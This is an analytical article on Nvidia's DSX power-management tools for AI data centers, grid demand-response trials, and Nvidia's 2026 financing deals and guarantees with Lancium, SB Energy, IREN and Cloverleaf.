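Lancium agreed to use two parts of DSX to get more computing out of limited grid connections. According to the announcement in BIC Magazine, DSX MaxLPS (short for "maximum land, power, shell") will allow up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget. DSX Flex will adjust a campus's power consumption to grid conditions, much as Lancium's software did for Bitcoin miners. Nvidia argues that utilities may connect a flexible campus sooner or give it more power.

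Lancium needs its tenants' help both to run more chips per megawatt and to adjust demand. It can plan the land, substations and cooling around DSX, but MaxLPS works by sending power limits to a management chip in each server, and the servers at Abilene belong to Oracle.

### Where the spare power comes from

Data center designers usually reserve enough electricity for every rack to run at maximum power at once, which seldom happens. A GPU draws different amounts of power when it processes a prompt, generates the reply or waits for data, and other racks cannot use the power it leaves unused. Nvidia's technical blog gives the example of a group of racks that leaves 170 kW of its 540 kW budget unused, enough for one more rack.

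MaxLPS includes a program that measures how much power the GPUs draw and resets their power limits every few seconds. It lowers the limit where power is going unused and raises it elsewhere, keeping the group within its power budget. The program is too slow to respond to spikes that last milliseconds, so the hardware and electrical protection have to handle them. Nvidia still advises designers to size the wiring near each rack for maximum power, so the savings come from the building's total supply and its grid connection.

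This works best for inference (running finished models) because thousands of users send requests at different times. In a large training run, the chips work through the same steps together, so their power use tends to peak at the same time. Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less headroom and suggests that owners build space for the full number of racks but leave some empty while a site does mostly training.

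Capping each chip's power frees more power. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher speed, so its power use rises faster than its output, and a small cut in power slows it only a little. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) tested this on the A100, an older Nvidia GPU with a typical maximum of 400 watts. Limits slightly below 400 watts slowed jobs only modestly, but lower limits slowed them much more, especially during a model's initial training.

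The remaining savings come from warmer cooling water. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin racks to take in coolant at 45 °C. Water that warm can lose its heat to the outside air on most days without chillers, the refrigeration machines that use much of a cooling system's electricity. Nvidia puts the ratio of total power to IT load at 1.25 for its previous generation, Blackwell, and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. On a 100 MW site, that drop would raise the power available to computers from 80 MW to 91 MW.

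Lancium's campuses may gain less than this. According to Nvidia's documentation, a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need some for much of the year and chillers in the worst heat. West Texas is closer to Arizona. A campus there needs the most power for cooling on summer afternoons, when the grid is also under strain, so it can't count on using that power for chips all year.

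### What 40% more chips would deliver

If a campus installs 40% more chips without using more power, each chip gets 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 71%, of the power it had before. If each chip still runs at 90% of its former speed, total output is 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26 times what it was, a gain of 26%. The gain would be only 12% if the chips ran at 80% of their former speed, and it would disappear at about 71%.

The table applies this to a campus with 1 GW of IT load, using Epoch AI's costs and assuming that the extra racks need no additional construction.

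| | Ordinary design | With 40% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 100% | 71% |
| Speed per chip | 100% | 90% |
| Total output | 100% | 126% |
| Cost of computers | $26 billion | $36.4 billion |
| Cost of the rest of the campus | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Total cost | $38 billion | $48.4 billion |

Cost rises by 27% and output by 26%, so a unit of computing costs about the same, apart from the saving on electricity. Building another 260 MW elsewhere would add the same output for about $9.9 billion instead of $10.4 billion, but it requires a second site with power. MaxLPS makes financial sense for an owner that would otherwise have to wait for that site.

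Nvidia benefits more clearly, because in this example it sells 40% more chips to a customer who gets 26% more computing. Lancium's agreement to design for MaxLPS could therefore increase Nvidia's sales for each megawatt Lancium connects, if tenants buy Nvidia's chips and fill the extra racks.

### Has anyone measured the gain?

The 40% is a projection for Vera Rubin, and testing is still in progress, according to Nvidia's online overview. The overview gives an illustrative figure of 400 GPUs per megawatt, with total power, including cooling and losses, at 1.1 times what the computers use. That leaves 909 kW of each megawatt for the computers. A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and has a maximum design power of 227 kW, so an owner that reserved the maximum for each rack could fit about 288 GPUs per megawatt. The illustrative 400 is 39% more, which is probably where the 40% claim comes from.

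However, few owners need to start from the maximum setting. Nvidia's chips have a fixed lower setting, called MaxQ, that gives the most computing per watt. Nvidia had earlier claimed that using MaxQ lets a 500 MW site run up to 30% more GPUs. If both claims use the same starting point, the rest of MaxLPS adds about 8% more chips, from 130 to 140 for every original 100.

Nvidia has also tested MaxLPS on inference. It cut the power reserved for each rack from 125 to 90 kW on a Blackwell system and from 136 to 101 kW on Vera Rubin, and reported no loss of throughput. The same supply could then power 39% more Blackwell racks or 35% more Vera Rubin racks. These results are better than the example above, where each chip lost a tenth of its speed, but Nvidia chose the models and settings. The 136 kW starting level is also well below the 227 kW maximum, so the test and the projection evidently measure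 rack power differently.

The only published result from a customer comes from Lambda, an AI cloud. According to Nvidia, Lambda ran 19 servers on a power budget meant for 16 in a five-rack test and produced 24% more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It achieved this gain with less than half the advertised increase in chips. Each server did about 4% more work with 16% less power available to it. Lower power limits alone can't explain that, so Lambda probably tuned its software as well, which might have helped the original 16 servers too.

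No university or independent laboratory appears to have published a measurement. Nvidia names CoreWeave, Nscale and Firmus among the companies deploying MaxLPS, so more results may follow. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot* describes a test that customers can run. It compares four managed racks with three unmanaged ones and checks that the slowest replies don't get much slower. The power-sharing program is still a developer preview, and Nvidia warns against using it for live services outside authorized collaborations.

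### From a grid signal to a slower job

MaxLPS keeps a campus within a fixed power limit, whereas Flex changes the limit. Suppose a utility asks a campus drawing 1 GW to use a quarter less from 5 to 8 p.m. The request usually arrives through a software company such as Emerald AI, a startup Nvidia has invested in. Flex checks the request against the campus's commitments to the utility and sets a target of 750 MW for those three hours. Another program, DSX Exchange, sends the target to the systems that manage the computers.

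Batteries can provide some or all of the reduction. In Nvidia's reference design, they connect at the campus substation, along with any on-site generators, so they can replace grid power while the computers run as usual. Covering the whole reduction would take 750 megawatt-hours of storage.

Otherwise the computers have to use less power. MaxLPS can lower the GPUs' power limits, but Emerald AI's program, Conductor, selects which jobs should run. It sorts jobs by how much delay each customer will accept (Dina, 2026, *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*). It then slows, pauses or moves the ones that can wait.

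Slowing a job takes effect almost immediately. Pausing it saves more power, but a training job must first store its progress or lose work. Conductor can also leave a job running on fewer GPUs. Moving users' requests to another data center keeps the service going if that data center has idle chips and the extra distance doesn't delay replies too much.

When the event ends, the paused jobs resume and the batteries need recharging. The campus has to restore power gradually, because resuming everything at once could push its draw above the pre-event level and create a second peak. Recharging the batteries in this example at 100 MW would take at least seven and a half hours. The campus also reports its response to the utility, but meter readings determine whether it met its commitment.

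### Trials so far

Emerald AI's first field trial took place in May 2025 at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Colangelo and colleagues, most of whom work for Emerald AI, ran a mix of training and inference on 256 A100 GPUs. They assigned each job to one of four tiers. The strictest allowed no loss of performance, and the others allowed average speed to fall by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours.

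Two local utilities set the targets. On a day of peak demand for each utility, Conductor had to cut the cluster's power by 25%, hold it there for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp down and up again, and it met the targets both times. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its tier. In one of the four job mixes, 14 of the 32 servers ran jobs in the strictest tier. If all servers normally drew the same power, the other 18 would have had to cut their power by about 44% to reach the 25% target.

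The trial shows that the method works on a small scale. At 400 watts each, the GPUs together could draw about 100 kW, so the reduction was at most 26 kW. The team measured only the GPUs' power, whereas a utility would measure the whole site's. The team had also profiled each job in advance, which would be harder at a cloud company whose customers bring new jobs every day.

Later trials tested faster and longer reductions on newer chips. The London figures come from National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, and the Oregon figures from an Emerald AI press release.

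| Trial | Computers | Deepest reduction | Longest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 A100 GPUs | 25% | 3 hours |
| London, December 2025 | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 40% | 10 hours |
| Hillsboro, Oregon, announced March 2026 | Blackwell Ultra systems, number not published | Over 25% | 24 hours |

In London, the cluster shed 30% of its load in about 30 seconds, fast enough to help in some grid emergencies. In Oregon, Emerald AI simulated the June 2021 heat wave and cut demand for more than six hours on each of three consecutive days. It called this its largest and most advanced joint trial with Nvidia, but did not say how much power the computers used. In another trial, it moved inference from Virginia to Chicago to reduce demand in Virginia during a winter peak.

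A much larger test of Flex is behind its original schedule. Nvidia and its partners are building Aurora, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, to use Flex commercially. S&P Global (2025) reported that it would open in the first half of 2026. By March, Fortune (2026) reported that it would open later in the year, once a series of pilots had succeeded. Its opening had not been announced by early December. Even Aurora will have less than a tenth of the capacity of a 1 GW campus.

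### How much room is there on the grid?

The best-known estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They calculated how much constant new demand could fit under the existing peaks if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed those peaks. They used nine years of hourly demand data for 22 grid regions, which cover about 95% of US peak demand.

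The amount of new demand there is room for depends on how much electricity the new users are willing to give up. There is room for 76 GW if they forgo 0.25% of what they could use in a year, 98 GW if they forgo 0.5%, and 126 GW if they forgo 1%. In the 0.5% case, they would have to cut back during about 177 hours a year, for around two hours each time.

Nvidia's claim of up to 100 GW is close to the 0.5% case. Colangelo and colleagues describe the requirement as a cut of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year. This is a fair average, because 0.5% of a year is 44 hours at full power, or about a quarter of full power over 177 hours. But the Duke team found that in 12% of the hours when cuts were necessary, perhaps 20 hours a year, the new users would have to cut their demand by more than half. None of the three trials reported a cut that deep, so a data center would probably need batteries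 or generators as well.

The estimate also leaves out local transmission limits. Nvidia's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* presents the 100 GW as power that AI data centers could use "immediately". This claim goes well beyond the Duke study, because each campus would still need a grid connection.

For Texas, the Duke team estimated that the existing grid has room for about 10 GW of new demand in the 0.5% case. Lancium's pipeline alone is 15 GW, and it is competing with hundreds of other projects. Flexibility could help some of Lancium's campuses connect sooner, but the existing grid could not supply the whole pipeline on these terms.

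### Why tenants might refuse

Tenants want to run their chips all the time, but the expected loss from Flex is small. A 25% cut for 200 hours a year equals 50 hours of full shutdown, or 0.6% of the year. If revenue fell in proportion to power, a campus the size of Childress, with revenue of around $8 billion a year, would lose about $46 million, far less than it would lose by opening a year late.

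For tenants that have promised their own customers uninterrupted service, the timing of power cuts matters more than the average loss. A company can delay a training run by three hours more easily than a chatbot's reply. Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that jobs with strict requirements may not be able to slow down at a single site. They propose moving such work elsewhere and offering customers lower prices or more computing in return for flexibility. Batteries can cover short events, but covering a 25% cut at a 1 GW campus during the 24-hour event in Oregon would require 6,000 megawatt-hours of storage.

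The small size of the trials matters most for training. In Phoenix, the largest job used 64 GPUs, so Conductor could choose among many small jobs. A frontier model's training run may occupy most of a campus, and slowing some of its chips holds up the others. The operator can lower the limits on all the chips together, which is simple to control, but every cut delays the whole run.

Larger commitments are starting to appear. Google has announced 1 GW of agreements to reduce data center demand, an announcement cited in the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). In September, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI formed an alliance to seek faster grid connections for data centers that make verifiable promises to cut demand. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, argues that utilities should judge a site by how quickly, how predictably and for how long it responds,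 whatever equipment it uses. Under that standard, a campus could meet its obligations with batteries, without reducing the tenant's computing.

Tenants have the most reason to accept such terms when doing so gets them a connection they could not otherwise have. A tenant that already has firm power gains little from Flex beyond any payments for cutting its demand, and in Texas it may have to shut down in an emergency anyway. Lancium will therefore find it easier to write flexibility into leases for projects in its pipeline than to add it to leases it has already signed.

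## Nvidia's deals with SB Energy, IREN and Cloverleaf

As far as is publicly known, Lancium's tenants choose their own chips. SB Energy, by contrast, agreed that its Ohio campus would hold only Nvidia's AI computers. In return, Nvidia agreed on 17 August 2026, a week before Lancium confirmed Nvidia's investment, to guarantee part of what OpenAI will owe SB Energy on a 20-year lease. Nvidia also made two smaller deals for access to sites that year. In May it obtained a right to buy shares in IREN, an AI cloud company whose Texas campus is close to Lancium's at Childress. On 21 August it bought a minority stake in Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a young company that finds sites and arranges power for them.

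### The Ohio campus and its lenders

SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, is building the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. The part Nvidia has guaranteed will have 4.25 GW of IT load, about five times as much as Abilene's eight buildings, and OpenAI is eventually to be the customer for 8 GW. According to Nvidia's announcement, SoftBank and SB Energy will build at least 10 GW of new power generation. That is at least 1.25 GW for each gigawatt of IT load, enough for cooling and losses at an efficient site. They will also spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid with AEP Ohio, a sister company of AEP Texas.

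Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, whose other shareholders include OpenAI itself. Nobody has published the size of Nvidia's stake. The money is a small part of what SB Energy needs. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt, the first 4.25 GW would cost about $51 billion to build, excluding the computers and probably the power plants. SB Energy had not settled how to raise the rest when Nvidia announced the deal. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer) cited people who expected equity first, from SoftBank and perhaps an IPO, and then project loans and possibly bonds.

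The guarantee exists mainly for those lenders, because OpenAI is unprofitable and has no investment-grade rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) describes the guarantee as a substitute for such a rating. If SB Energy borrowed $40 billion, for example, and the guarantee lowered the interest rate by two percentage points, the company would save $800 million a year. Without the guarantee, lenders might have refused to lend at all. The contract form Nvidia published with its August quarterly report states that the landlord would sign the lease only if Nvidia gave the guarantee.

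### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July, reports suggested Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion. Its shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to Fortune (2026). By 14 August, the proposed guarantee was below $120 billion and covered only half of the campus. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, attributed the cut to investors' concern about Nvidia's risk. Nvidia signed a $105 billion guarantee three days later.

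Most of the reduction came from covering less capacity. If the original $250 billion was for all 8 GW, the same terms would have come to about $133 billion for 4.25 GW. The other $28 billion came from guaranteeing less per gigawatt, about $25 billion instead of $31 billion. Nvidia also has an option to guarantee about 3.8 GW more, which at the lower rate would add roughly $94 billion and bring the total to nearly $200 billion. Investors were therefore relieved in August partly because Nvidia had postponed a decision it could still make.

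The negotiators also changed the guarantee to cover the value of the buildings instead of what OpenAI owed, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). Lawyers call this a residual value guarantee. Dina compares it to a car lease, in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a certain amount when the driver returns it.

State of AI, by contrast, describes Nvidia in its headline as guaranteeing OpenAI's rent. Each description is partly right. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI fails to meet its obligations, but the amount depends on how much the landlord can get for the site from somebody else. Under a plain rent guarantee, Nvidia would be left paying for 20 years whether or not another tenant wanted the building.

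### What would make Nvidia pay

The guarantee can take effect only if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or if it misses payments, fails to correct this in the time allowed, and the landlord intends to end the lease. Before then, Nvidia can make a missed payment itself to keep the lease in force, but it does not have to.

Once the landlord notifies Nvidia of a default, Nvidia has a fixed period to check the facts and choose what to do.

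| Nvidia's choice | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant |
| Find a new tenant | The landlord tries to lease the site to someone else |
| Sell | The landlord puts the property on the market |
| Let the lease end | The landlord terminates the lease |
| Wait | Nvidia decides within a year and pays certain costs in the meantime |

The right to take over the lease could be valuable if OpenAI defaulted while sites with power were still scarce, because Nvidia could keep the campus on the existing terms and pass it to another customer. If sites were plentiful, Nvidia could let the landlord sell, and pay the loss.

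According to Nvidia's notice to the securities regulator, quoted in Universal Asset Owners (2026), Nvidia covers that loss by paying "an amount generally equal to any shortfall" between a lease's guaranteed minimum value and what the landlord recovers from a new lease or a sale. If a building with a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion sold for $6 billion after costs, Nvidia would owe $4 billion. If it sold for $11 billion, Nvidia would owe nothing.

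The landlord must spend the tenant's security deposit and a reserve fund before it asks Nvidia to cover unpaid running costs. It also has to pursue the tenant's parent company and insurance while it pursues Nvidia, and whatever it collects lowers the limit on Nvidia's liability by the same amount.

Nvidia avoids much of the construction risk because it owes no shortfall payment on a building that is not ready for service. SB Energy's lenders will therefore want protection against delays and cost overruns. The form defines a separate payment for a lease that ends before the building is ready, but Nvidia blacked out the terms, so it is unclear who would owe the payment or in what circumstances.

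The $105 billion limit applies to shortfall payments, so Nvidia could spend more. If it took over a lease, it would owe rent but could use the building. The form also appears to allow some running costs on top of the limit.

OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out. State of AI argues that the promise is nearly worthless because OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. That is a slight overstatement, since a company that misses payments during a cash shortage or a dispute can recover later, and even an insolvent company usually has assets for its creditors to share. Still, Nvidia warns investors that it may not be repaid promptly or in full, so the promise is not a reason to reduce the $105 billion figure.

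### How the exposure grows and shrinks

Nvidia takes on the $105 billion in stages. SB Energy will build the first 4.25 GW in nine phases, and each guarantee generally takes effect only when OpenAI's lease on that phase begins. Nvidia expects the first to start in its fiscal year 2029, which covers almost all of calendar 2028. The amount at risk in each phase then falls over the 20-year lease as OpenAI pays.

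Nvidia left the schedule of guaranteed values out of the published form. The table therefore assumes nine phases of $11.7 billion each, starting six months apart, with each guarantee shrinking by the same amount every year. The last phase would then begin in 2032. Rooprai and Bautzer report construction jobs at the campus through that year.

| Time since the first lease began | Phases leased | Nvidia's maximum exposure |
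|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | $11.7 billion |
| 2 years | 5 | $55.4 billion |
| 4 years | 9 | $94.5 billion |
| 10 years | 9 | $63.0 billion |
| 15 years | 9 | $36.8 billion |
| 20 years | 8 | $10.5 billion |
| 24 years | 0 | $0 |

On these assumptions, the exposure never reaches $105 billion, because the guarantees on the early phases have shrunk by the time the last phase opens. The actual guarantees could shrink more slowly. Rent on a long lease often rises over time, and a landlord repaying a large loan owes most of the principal for many years, so SB Energy's lenders would have wanted the guaranteed values to fall slowly at first.

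The guarantee can also end early. The published reasons include:

- OpenAI or its parent obtains a good enough credit rating
- OpenAI supplies a letter of credit, a surety bond or a bank guarantee instead
- a replacement tenant, or a company backing it, has a good enough rating
- OpenAI ends the lease in a way the lease allows

Nvidia blacked out the required ratings and three other reasons the guarantee could end early. The rating clause makes sense for both companies, since lenders no longer need Nvidia's guarantee once OpenAI's own credit is strong. But Nvidia will probably be released early only if OpenAI does well. If OpenAI remains a weak borrower, the guarantee stays in place when Nvidia is most likely to have to pay.

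### Twenty years of exclusivity

In exchange, the campus has to use Nvidia's designs for AI computing for at least 20 years from the start of each lease, with limited exceptions that Nvidia has not published. This requirement is much stronger than anything Lancium has announced. OpenAI also buys computing on AMD's chips, and without the clause it could have filled later phases in Ohio with them, or replaced Nvidia's chips after a few years. The published form does not make clear whether the exclusivity would survive if the guarantee ended early. If it does, a good credit rating for OpenAI would end Nvidia's liability while the campus remained bound to Nvidia's designs.

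SB Energy and OpenAI also need Nvidia's consent to amend the lease or the power agreements, and Nvidia does not have to honor changes it did not approve. Another clause lets Nvidia enter the site to remove or sell its equipment, which would be useful if it leased chips to OpenAI or lent OpenAI the money to buy them. State of AI cites a report that Nvidia had discussed financing up to $350 billion of chips for the campus, separately from the guarantee, but the August documents contain no such commitment.

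Nvidia had previously guaranteed the data center leases of smaller AI clouds in return for warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. In Ohio it received exclusivity instead, and it is paying for its shares in SB Energy.

### Is $105 billion a lot for this site?

Spread over the capacity and the length of the leases, the limit comes to:

$105 billion ÷ 4.25 GW ÷ 20 years = about $1.24 billion per gigawatt per year

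This figure is useful for comparing the guarantee with what OpenAI might owe, but Nvidia will not pay it every year. If SB Energy spends $12 billion per gigawatt of IT load and recovers it over 20 years at 7% interest, the rent would be about $1.1 billion a year. A gigawatt of IT load needs about 1.25 GW in total, so at 70% average use and an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour, electricity would add roughly $0.4 billion. The guarantee would then cover about four-fifths of the combined $1.5 billion. This fits Nvidia's statement that it has guaranteed only defined portions of the lease and power payments.

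For Nvidia, the more important comparison is with its own sales. It estimates sales of $150–200 billion for each generation of systems, which would yield a gross profit of about $112–150 billion if its 75% margin holds. Filling the site once would therefore earn Nvidia more than the most it could owe in shortfall payments. With Epoch AI's lower figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for all servers and networking, sales would be about $110 billion and gross profit about $83 billion, somewhat less than that maximum.

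The phases also reduce the risk that Nvidia will guarantee buildings that never produce sales. Each phase would carry a guarantee of about $11.7 billion, and Nvidia estimates that it would bring in $17–22 billion of revenue when OpenAI first equips it. If OpenAI failed after three phases, Nvidia would lose the sales it expected from the other six, but the guarantees for those six would not have taken effect.

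This comparison favors the deal in two ways. It assumes that somebody pays Nvidia in cash for the chips. If Nvidia financed the chips, it could lose money on both the chips and the guarantee. The comparison also counts every sale in Ohio as additional. But Nvidia told investors in August that it was short of some supplies, and a company that sells everything it can make would have sold many of the same chips elsewhere. The exclusivity is worth most in later years, when Nvidia may have more chips to sell and stronger competitors.

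Nvidia expects the site to use several generations of chips over 20 years. If it uses four, Nvidia's estimate implies sales of $7–9 billion per gigawatt per year, about six to eight times the $1.24 billion. However, an OpenAI default in the early years would prevent many of those sales, so comparing the largest possible loss with four generations of revenue is misleading.

Rooprai and Bautzer report that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimates Nvidia could make $600 billion from all its business with OpenAI by 2030 by supplying 16 GW, including the second half of the Ohio campus. The schedule looks tight, because only the first 800 MW in Ohio is due in 2028.

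### What the campus would be worth without OpenAI

Nvidia's loss depends on who would want the campus after a default. Huang argues that a good site keeps its value because many kinds of customers can use Nvidia's chips, so another AI company, a cloud provider or an ordinary business could replace OpenAI. This is plausible if OpenAI fails for reasons specific to the company, such as losing customers to a competitor. The competitor would then need more computing and would find a finished campus with power attractive.

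State of AI points out that OpenAI might instead fail because overall demand for AI had fallen. Other AI companies would then have spare computing capacity, lenders would be cautious, and few tenants would sign up for several gigawatts in rural Ohio. Nvidia's chip sales would also be falling. In the simple schedule above, a default four years after the first lease would leave $94.5 billion guaranteed. If the landlord recovered 80% of that from new tenants or buyers, Nvidia would owe about $19 billion. If it recovered only 40%, Nvidia would owe about $57 billion. No one has had to find a new tenant for an AI campus this large, so there is no record on which to base an estimate.

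The exclusivity clause makes the problem a little worse because a new tenant would also have to use Nvidia's computers. Google and Amazon, two of the companies best able to take over such a large lease, design their own chips. Nvidia could give up its rights, and presumably would if the alternative were paying many billions of dollars.

The power supply should hold its value better than the buildings. PJM is short of generating capacity, so other customers could probably use any electricity that OpenAI no longer wanted. The landlord has to make reasonable efforts to reduce unpaid costs under the power agreements, which it could do by selling the electricity elsewhere.

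None of this could cost Nvidia much before 2028, because no lease has begun. Coverage of Nvidia's November results still put the guarantee at $105 billion, so Nvidia had apparently not used its option on the rest of the campus by then. Rooprai and Bautzer's sources expected little delay from local opposition, citing the state's support, the federal land on the site and $80 million for community projects. These sources were familiar with the deal and may have been involved in it, so they may not be impartial, but Ohio has not adopted a pause like the one in Texas.

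### IREN: a right to buy shares later

Nvidia put far less money at risk in its deal with IREN. The deal gave Nvidia a five-year right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each, or $2.1 billion, according to *Nvidia's 2026 AI equity portfolio crosses $40B* (2026), a digest of a CNBC report. It accompanied plans for up to 5 GW of data centers using Nvidia's systems and a $3.4 billion cloud services contract, apparently with Nvidia as the customer.

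IREN's shares closed at $56.85 before the announcement, so the agreement's $70 price was 23% higher. Nvidia has no reason to use the right while the shares trade below $70. The table compares the right with buying the same 30 million shares at $56.85, which would have cost about $1.7 billion.

| IREN's share price later | Gain from the right to buy at $70 | Gain or loss on shares bought at $56.85 |
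|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0 | −$0.51 billion |
| $56.85 | $0 | $0 |
| $70 | $0 | $0.39 billion |
| $100 | $0.90 billion | $1.29 billion |
| $140 | $2.10 billion | $2.49 billion |

Nvidia gives up some of the gain and avoids the loss. IREN's other shareholders bear the cost, because if the share price rises to $100, IREN will have to sell shares to Nvidia for $30 less than each is worth. They may still consider this a good bargain, since the agreement could help IREN attract customers and lenders.

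A right like this has value from the first day, even with the shares below $70, because the price has five years to rise. Assuming annual volatility of 60% and an interest rate of 4%, the standard option-pricing formula gives a value of about $28 a share, or $850 million in total. Nvidia put a much lower value on such rights in its quarterly report. That quarter it received warrants in public companies with terms of three to five years and a total face amount of $4.8 billion, and it valued them together at $824 million on 26 July. Nvidia did not name the companies, but the dates and terms match the IREN deal.

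If the IREN right is in that total, Nvidia evidently valued it well below $850 million. IREN's shares may have fallen by July, or the right may come with conditions that reduce its value. "Up to 30 million" would fit an agreement in which Nvidia earns the right gradually as IREN installs more Nvidia systems, but it could also mean that Nvidia may buy fewer shares. If the right depends on installations, IREN's shareholders give something up only as the business grows, whereas an unconditional right would reward Nvidia even if the 5 GW were never built.

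The right does little to pay for those data centers. At Epoch AI's rates, 5 GW would cost between $135 billion and $190 billion including computers, depending on whether the figure also includes cooling. IREN would receive the $2.1 billion only if Nvidia used the right, probably after the shares had risen and IREN could raise money easily from others. The cloud contract is more useful at the start because lenders can count on the income, but $3.4 billion would cover the cost of building and equipping only about 90 MW. The plans probably include sites other than Childress, where the digest places all 5 GW, because a 5 GW site would be four times the size of the largest AI data center running today.

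In the same quarter, Nvidia began offering some AI clouds a new kind of contract. The cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent the resulting capacity, typically for six years. The company can therefore borrow against Nvidia's commitment before finding other customers. If it finds a customer willing to pay more, it can sell them the capacity instead, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue. Nvidia has not named the clouds that signed, and IREN's contract may be an ordinary one.

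IREN already owned its land and was buying Nvidia's chips, so the right to buy shares probably secures fewer additional sales than the exclusivity in Ohio. The right mainly lets Nvidia profit if its support makes IREN more valuable. As of December 2026, Nvidia had more than four years left to decide whether to buy.

### Cloverleaf: sites at an earlier stage

Cloverleaf works at an earlier stage of development than SB Energy or IREN. Dina describes it as an intermediary between utilities and data center developers. It arranges the site and the electricity, and developers then build data centers there and lease them to cloud companies and AI labs. Cloverleaf started in 2024 with $300 million from the investment firms NGP and Sandbrook Capital.

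Cloverleaf solves a problem for both utilities and builders. A utility knows where its network has room for a large new user but does not want to reserve that room for a developer who may never build. A builder wants to start as soon as it has a tenant and cannot wait several years for grid studies. Cloverleaf can spend those years negotiating with the utility and landowners before a builder is involved. Like Lancium, it takes the risk that a site never gets power, and it also takes the risk that nobody wants the site once power is available.

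Neither company disclosed the terms of Nvidia's investment. The Wall Street Journal reported on the morning of the deal that Nvidia was expected to invest several hundred million dollars. Even $300 million for a minority stake would value Cloverleaf at more than $600 million, twice what it raised in 2024. If Nvidia bought 20%, as it reportedly did at Lancium, the value would be at least $1.5 billion. These are rough minimums, but they suggest that investors valued sites with power much more highly than they had two years earlier.

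Nvidia's stake in Cloverleaf, like its stake in Lancium, probably gives it early information about sites and some say in their design. But its influence may end when a builder takes over, because a company that prepares sites and hands them on has little say in which chips the eventual tenant buys. Lancium, by contrast, stays on as landlord. Nvidia has not announced any exclusive rights at Cloverleaf's sites, and the size of its stake was still not public in early December 2026.

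## How the deals compare, and the dispute over Nvidia financing its own market

Nvidia's four land and power deals of 2026 expose it to losses ranging from a few hundred million dollars at Cloverleaf to more than $100 billion in Ohio.

| Company | What Nvidia has | Money at risk | Capacity | Exclusive to Nvidia? | Loss if demand for AI computing falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Minority stake | Reported $2 billion, plus up to $1 billion | 4 GW leased, pipeline of more than 15 GW | None announced | Up to the price of the shares |
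| SB Energy | Shares, and a guarantee covering OpenAI's leases | $1.5 billion in shares, up to $105 billion guaranteed | 4.25 GW of IT load, option on about 3.8 GW more | Yes, for at least 20 years from the start of each lease | The shares, plus any shortfall if OpenAI defaults |
| IREN | Right to buy shares at $70, and a cloud contract | $3.4 billion contract; $2.1 billion more only if Nvidia buys the shares | Up to 5 GW planned | None announced | The right becomes worthless, and Nvidia still owes its payments for computing |
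| Cloverleaf | Minority stake | Reported several hundred million dollars | Not published | None announced | Up to the price of the shares |

The Ohio guarantee makes up about nine-tenths of the money in the table, and SB Energy is the only one of the four developers known to have promised Nvidia an exclusive site. These facts are probably connected. SB Energy needed a backer with strong credit for OpenAI for 20 years, so Nvidia could ask for a lot in return. Lancium already had Blackstone's money and other interested investors, so Nvidia had less bargaining power.

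Nvidia's stakes in land developers also carry a different risk from the guarantee. The Lancium stake partly hedges against a power shortage, because the shares should do well if power stays scarce and limits chip sales. If grid connections became easy to get, the shares would probably fall, but Nvidia's customers could build faster and buy more chips. The stake doesn't protect Nvidia against a fall in demand for AI computing, which would hurt both the shares and chip sales.

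### Nvidia's wider commitments

Nvidia's investment in Lancium is a small item in its accounts. The table shows the main ways Nvidia was supporting customers and other AI companies on 26 July 2026. The guarantees include the one for Ohio, although Nvidia signed it in August.

| Item | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in private companies and similar holdings (non-marketable equity) | $47.9 billion | Already acquired |
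| Promises to buy more shares | $25 billion | $18 billion of it by January 2027, if the companies meet certain conditions |
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | From 2027, less whatever capacity other customers take |
| Data center leases that Nvidia expects to pass to other companies | $20 billion | Over about 15 years, once the buildings are ready |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion | Only if a partner defaults |

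A total for the whole column would be misleading because the first row estimates the value of the shares Nvidia owns, including $9.1 billion of paper gains, and the last is the most Nvidia could owe under its guarantees. The $25 billion may include Lancium's $3 billion if Nvidia had signed the agreement by 26 July, but Nvidia does not list the companies included. Nvidia also owned about $48 billion of shares in public companies and $3.3 billion of stakes in infrastructure financiers, bringing its total portfolio to almost $100 billion.

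In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* described the company as "something of a central bank" for AI clouds. Parekh (2026), an investment newsletter, breaks the total into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investment. The last three rows of the table add up to the same $164.5 billion, so the total evidently includes the $105 billion for the Ohio campus of OpenAI, which is an AI lab rather than an AI cloud. Without that $105 billion, the total is about $67 billion.

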